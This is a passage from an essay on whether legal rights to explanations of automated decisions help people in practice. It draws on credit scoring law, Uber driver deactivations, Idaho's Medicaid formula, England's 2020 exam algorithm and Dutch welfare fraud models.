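| UK rules since February 2026 | The institution provides information, then the person asks for a review | Information about the automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| US credit notices | The lender writes to the applicant | The principal reasons, or notice that she can ask for them | The bureau investigates disputed data |

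Anna lives in the UK, but her problem might be easiest to solve in the United States. The lender would send her a letter without her asking, which would probably list the missed payment among its reasons and explain how to get the entry checked. European law would serve her better if her record were accurate and she wanted to argue about her nursing contract, because she could ask a person at the bank to reconsider. An American lender has no general duty to reconsider, even after a bureau has corrected her file.

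In 2024, Colorado passed a law that combined the two approaches. It would have required organisations using high-risk AI to give people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and passed another statute on the subject in 2026, so people in Colorado may not now have the rights set out in the original text.

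### From an explanation to a different decision

None of these laws guarantees that a wrong refusal will be reversed, and none of the rulings from Luxembourg, Karlsruhe or Vienna ordered a company to give anyone a loan or a phone contract. SmarterArticles concludes that European law may produce explanations that are "technically correct, legally defensible and almost useless" to the people who receive them. Górski expresses the same worry with the phrase "regulatory fiction".

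The courts have partly answered whether formal compliance is enough. SCHUFA's letter of October 2023 was detailed and full of numbers, and it rated every type of data. The German judges nevertheless held that it would fall short if the scores had influenced a contract, because a reader could not tell from it how SCHUFA had reached its ratings. Under the Court of Justice's standard, too, the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision. A lender that sends a true but useless explanation now takes a legal risk, although it faces legal consequences only if somebody sues.

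The courts have been less helpful about what happens after someone challenges a decision. In August 2025, a regional court in Landshut dismissed a claim against SCHUFA, holding that a score is a value judgement and so cannot be "incorrect" (LG Landshut, 2025). On this view, a person can have a false entry corrected but not a bad score. Freiesleben and colleagues would object that a score can be wrong, since it estimates a probability and may be far from the true one. If other courts follow Landshut, the right to correct data will help people like Anna but not those whose data are accurate and whose score comes from a poor model. They would have to rely on the right to contest, and the GDPR doesn't specify how convincing their case must be or when the bank must change its decision.

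The person who reviews the case usually works for the institution that made the decision. A legal right to human review therefore has all the weaknesses of human oversight, and the reviewer may have only the same score and list of reasons. But unlike participants in those experiments, the applicant has a legal right to put her own evidence in front of the reviewer. For Anna, a letter from the original lender would probably be enough.

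An explanation can also help people claim damages. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the ruling in CK's case could help people prove losses from a bad score, such as higher interest. The firm mentions a claimant who recovered interest losses in the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg. Damages don't reverse the decision, but having to pay them gives a bureau a reason to make fewer mistakes.

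The law may have had its largest effect on the scoring model itself. SCHUFA's older scores used more than 250 criteria, some of them hard to explain, according to a conference talk by Blasek (2025). In March 2026 it introduced a new score with only twelve. The timing is consistent with legal pressure, and a bureau that has to explain its criteria has a reason to use fewer. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues had asked for evidence of this kind of influence on designers, but the timing doesn't prove it. SCHUFA says its push for transparency began in 2022, before either European ruling, and Blasek traces the idea to a 2018 report by a German consumer affairs council.

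Legislators can also change a model directly. Germany's new rules on scoring, section 37a of its data protection act, took effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), which represents the digital industry, objected that a February draft banned the use of address data in scoring without exception. Unlike a right to information, such a ban protects people who never ask for an explanation and would not understand one. But it works only for problems that legislators have already noticed, and they learn of some of these from people who were refused without an explanation.

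The rulings cannot show how often ordinary applicants use these rights, because they come from the few people who were willing to spend years in court. Measuring this would require lenders and regulators to publish the number of requests, reviews and changed decisions. But a bank that received 300 requests, carried out 300 reviews and changed two decisions might have complied with every law in the table. Judging whether its customers had gained any power would also require knowing how many of the 300 refusals were wrong.

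## What happened when people challenged deployed systems

Before the Court of Justice ruled on credit scores, Uber drivers were already using European data protection law to challenge automated decisions. Their need was urgent because drivers lose their income from Uber as soon as it closes their accounts.

### Drivers who lost their accounts

Uber's anti-fraud software checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the messages Uber sent four drivers when it closed their accounts. In all four messages, Uber accused the driver of fraud and called the decision final, but only one message described what the driver had supposedly done. Supported by their union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, the drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

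Uber argued that the software only raised a suspicion and that two members of its risk team made each decision. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it for three of the drivers because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the outcome and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. According to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, the court considered the staff reviews little more than a "purely symbolic act".

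The fourth driver lost. Uber had sent only that driver a specific message and had interviewed them before closing the account, which the judges thought made real human involvement plausible. The driver who knew most about the accusation was therefore the only one who couldn't force Uber to say more. This result is partly defensible, because an interview gives a driver a chance to answer. But the judges were ruling on data protection, not on whether anyone had cheated, so an honest driver could have lost in the same way.

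The court ordered Uber to tell the other three which factors had led to their removal and roughly how much each counted. Uber responded with more details about its human reviews. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the union ADCU, reports that in October 2023 a judge held that Uber had disobeyed the order in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The two drivers still had not received the explanation they were entitled to, and the judge suggested that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information". The union is not neutral, but *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record of the case by the EU agency Eurofound, gives the same figures.

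In a separate case that Uber did not contest, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to reinstate six drivers. The judgment became public in April 2021. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* (2021) reported that Uber said it had not known about the case and would try to have the judgment set aside. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) featured a man who lost his London licence as well as his Uber account after Uber accused him of fraud. Magistrates restored one driver's licence on appeal, according to TaxiPoint.

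### The fine of 2026

More than 170 French Uber drivers took their grievances to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020. The case passed to the Dutch authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the fine to the "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated accounts. Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority's statement, quoted in Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026), dates these practices to between 2018 and 2022. It adds that Uber did not sufficiently inform drivers about the automated decisions, and that the violations have stopped.

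Uber is appealing the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever having automated permanent removals. It also considers the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers the software temporarily suspended for suspected fraud.

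Explanations contributed indirectly to the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped the French drivers ask for data about the decisions, and Sterling reports that these requests eventually led to the investigation. Uber had earlier been fined €10 million, partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to see their data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. But the main finding in 2026 was that nobody had looked at a driver's case before the driver lost the income, and a clear letter afterwards would not have fixed that.

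The fine doesn't compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation, and drivers have brought a separate one over the algorithm that sets their pay (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

### A secret spreadsheet in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that helps adults with developmental disabilities live in their communities. A formula turned an assessment of each person's needs into an annual budget. From 2011, many people received notices that their budgets had fallen, sometimes sharply, without an adequate reason. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on their behalf in K.W. v. Armstrong. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, but a federal judge ordered it to.

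The judge also stopped the state from cutting budgets until it had properly told people why, and an appeals court upheld this in 2015. The duty to explain individual decisions was effective here because people kept their old budgets until the state complied. Uber's drivers, by contrast, were still off the app while Uber's penalties grew.

Once the claimants' experts could examine the data, they found that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its records because of errors and gaps, and had built the formula on the rest. This was the formula's worst fault, and better notices would not have exposed it. In 2016 the court ruled that the budgets were arbitrary and violated the right to due process. The state later agreed to replace the formula.

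Suppose a woman had received a letter accurately explaining that her budget was $6,000 lower because her assessment no longer recorded that she needed help at night. If she did need that help, she could have had the assessment corrected. But the letter would not have told her about the discarded records, because they had nothing to do with her file.

The formula was an ordinary statistical one in a spreadsheet, simple enough to explain. People couldn't understand it because the state wouldn't let them see it.

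### Exam grades in England

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, was more open. When the government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, schools sent in the grade they expected for each pupil and a ranking of their pupils in every subject. For most classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the expected grades. It took the school's results from earlier years, adjusted them for the current pupils' previous attainment, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. For example, if 10% of a school's history pupils usually got an A or better and the adjustment changed nothing, the top two pupils in a class of 20 would get at least an A and the third would get a B, however good she was.

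About 39% of results in A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, were lower than schools had expected. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades because statistics for such small groups were too unreliable, and these classes were more common in private schools.

Ofqual published the full method, in a report of more than 300 pages, on the day pupils received their results. Pupils got only a grade, and could appeal only through their schools and on narrow grounds. They protested, lawyers prepared challenges, and four days after the results the government gave every pupil the higher of the school's expected grade and the algorithm's grade. Scotland had already abandoned the results of its system.

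Individual explanations played almost no part in this, but the rule was simple enough to explain a pupil's grade. Anyone who had heard of it could tell the third-ranked pupil that she got a B because too few people at her school had done well before her, and she could object to that without reading 300 pages. Selbst and Barocas's claim that people can judge a rule by intuition once they see it holds up well here. Publishing the method did not make it acceptable, as Pamuk points out, but it helped people reject it. If Ofqual had published it in June, people could have rejected it before anyone lost a university place.

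The remedy raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from about 28% under the algorithm to about 38%, but nobody reassessed what grade each pupil deserved. A pupil whose teacher had underrated her therefore gained nothing from the change.

### Dutch parents and welfare recipients

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud without telling them the rule it had applied or its reasons. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were mostly blacked out. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. A lawyer for some of the families, a few members of parliament, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept pressing for documents. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a damning parliamentary inquiry.

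An accurate explanation of a family's risk score could have revealed the role of nationality, but it would not have changed the rule that caused much of the harm. For years the Dutch tax authority, with the courts' approval, interpreted the law as requiring parents to repay the entire benefit if they could not prove they had paid their share of the childcare costs. A mother who could not document €300 might owe €20,000, and she would still have owed it even if she understood why the software had selected her. The country's highest administrative court abandoned this interpretation in October 2019.

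*Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a different Dutch system, which Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The model used 315 facts about each person, and in 2019 it led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations. The city did not tell people when a model had picked them. The city's auditor, the Rotterdam Court of Audit, disclosed the system in a critical report in 2021, and the city stopped using it the same year. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later found that the model performed poorly and singled out vulnerable groups. Of the dozens of cities the journalists had contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

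Buszydlik and colleagues identified five ways in which the Rotterdam system could have become unsafe. They concluded that explanation software, even if it worked as well as anyone could hope, could have reduced only two of these dangers. It might have helped officials interpret the model's output and helped recipients complain. But one standard method produced counterfactuals that changed up to 70 facts about a person, which is useless as advice. Explanations could not have repaired bad data or stopped the model from picking the same innocent person again because her details had stayed the same, as happened to some recipients.

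The fifth danger was that the city kept quiet about the model. The researchers rightly classify this as an organisational problem that software cannot solve, but a legal duty to explain each investigation would have forced the city to mention the model. Their analysis is also hypothetical, since Rotterdam never gave recipients explanations that anyone could study. And counting the dangers doesn't show how serious each one was. If most of the harm came from people being unable to complain effectively, reducing that one danger would have helped a lot.

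### What a good letter could have added

None of the institutions in these disputes began by giving everyone a faithful explanation of their own case, so the disputes are weak evidence that such explanations fail. We can still work out roughly what a good letter would have told people and what it would have missed.

| System | What a faithful letter could have revealed | What it would probably have missed |
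|---|---|---|
| Uber | The trips or ratings behind the removal | That any human review was a formality |
| Idaho budgets | Which part of the assessment lowered the budget | That the state had discarded most of its records |
| English exams | The pupil's rank and her school's past results | That small classes had an advantage |
| Dutch childcare benefits | That nationality had raised the risk score | Why small gaps in paperwork led to huge debts |
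| Rotterdam welfare | That a model had picked the recipient, and on what facts | That it picked some vulnerable groups too often |

Except in the exam case, the facts in the last column mattered at least as much as those in the middle one. To find the last column's facts, somebody had to see many cases at once or be able to demand documents. Judges did this in Idaho, a regulator did it for Uber's drivers, and auditors and journalists did it in Rotterdam. This supports the argument that institutions should justify whole systems. But none of these institutions volunteered the damaging facts, and if Idaho had written its own justification in 2011, it would probably not have mentioned the discarded records.

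Somebody also had to make the institution act on the facts once they were found. English pupils were in an unusually strong position because hundreds of thousands of them got their results on the same morning, they could compare grades with their classmates, and their parents could vote. Dutch parents each faced an accusation of fraud alone, and many waited years. Elections did little for them. Two months after the government resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats. Uber drivers also work alone, but they had a union that could bring their cases together.

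Individual explanations could be most useful to scattered people like the Dutch parents. If every parent's letter had listed a second nationality among the reasons, two parents comparing letters might have noticed that they had this in common.

### Corrections that nobody reports

Famous failures are a poor sample of challenges to automated decisions. A driver who learned which trip looked suspicious, sent Uber a receipt and was driving again the next day would not appear in a court judgment. If explanations led to 500 corrections a year outside court and failed in five cases that went to court, anyone who studied only the court cases would conclude that explanations never work.

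Credit records are the most likely place to find corrections that took no lawsuit or newspaper campaign. In a study the US Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with a researcher's help. About a quarter found at least one possible error that could matter to a lender, and about a fifth of all participants got something corrected after filing a dispute. For about one in 20 participants, the correction raised their credit score enough that they might have got a cheaper loan.

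But these people were reading their whole credit reports and had not been sent an explanation of a particular refusal. The study is better evidence for letting people see their data than for explaining decisions to them. An American refusal letter could prompt a person like Anna to make the same check. It is much harder to establish how often such a letter alone leads to a correction, because a bureau that deletes a false entry has no reason to record why the customer checked.

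The disputes also involved very different technology. A statistician could write out Idaho's formula or Ofqual's method, and Uber's fraud software relied on rules. The Dutch tax authority and Rotterdam used models that learned patterns from data. In Idaho, experts could find the fault once they had the formula and the records behind it. A description of Rotterdam's model would have revealed much less, because its 315 inputs form 49,455 possible pairs to check for bias. Groups defined by more than two inputs add many more combinations, and single mothers took about five inputs to define. Outsiders could test how the model treated such groups because the city had handed over the model, its code and its training data.
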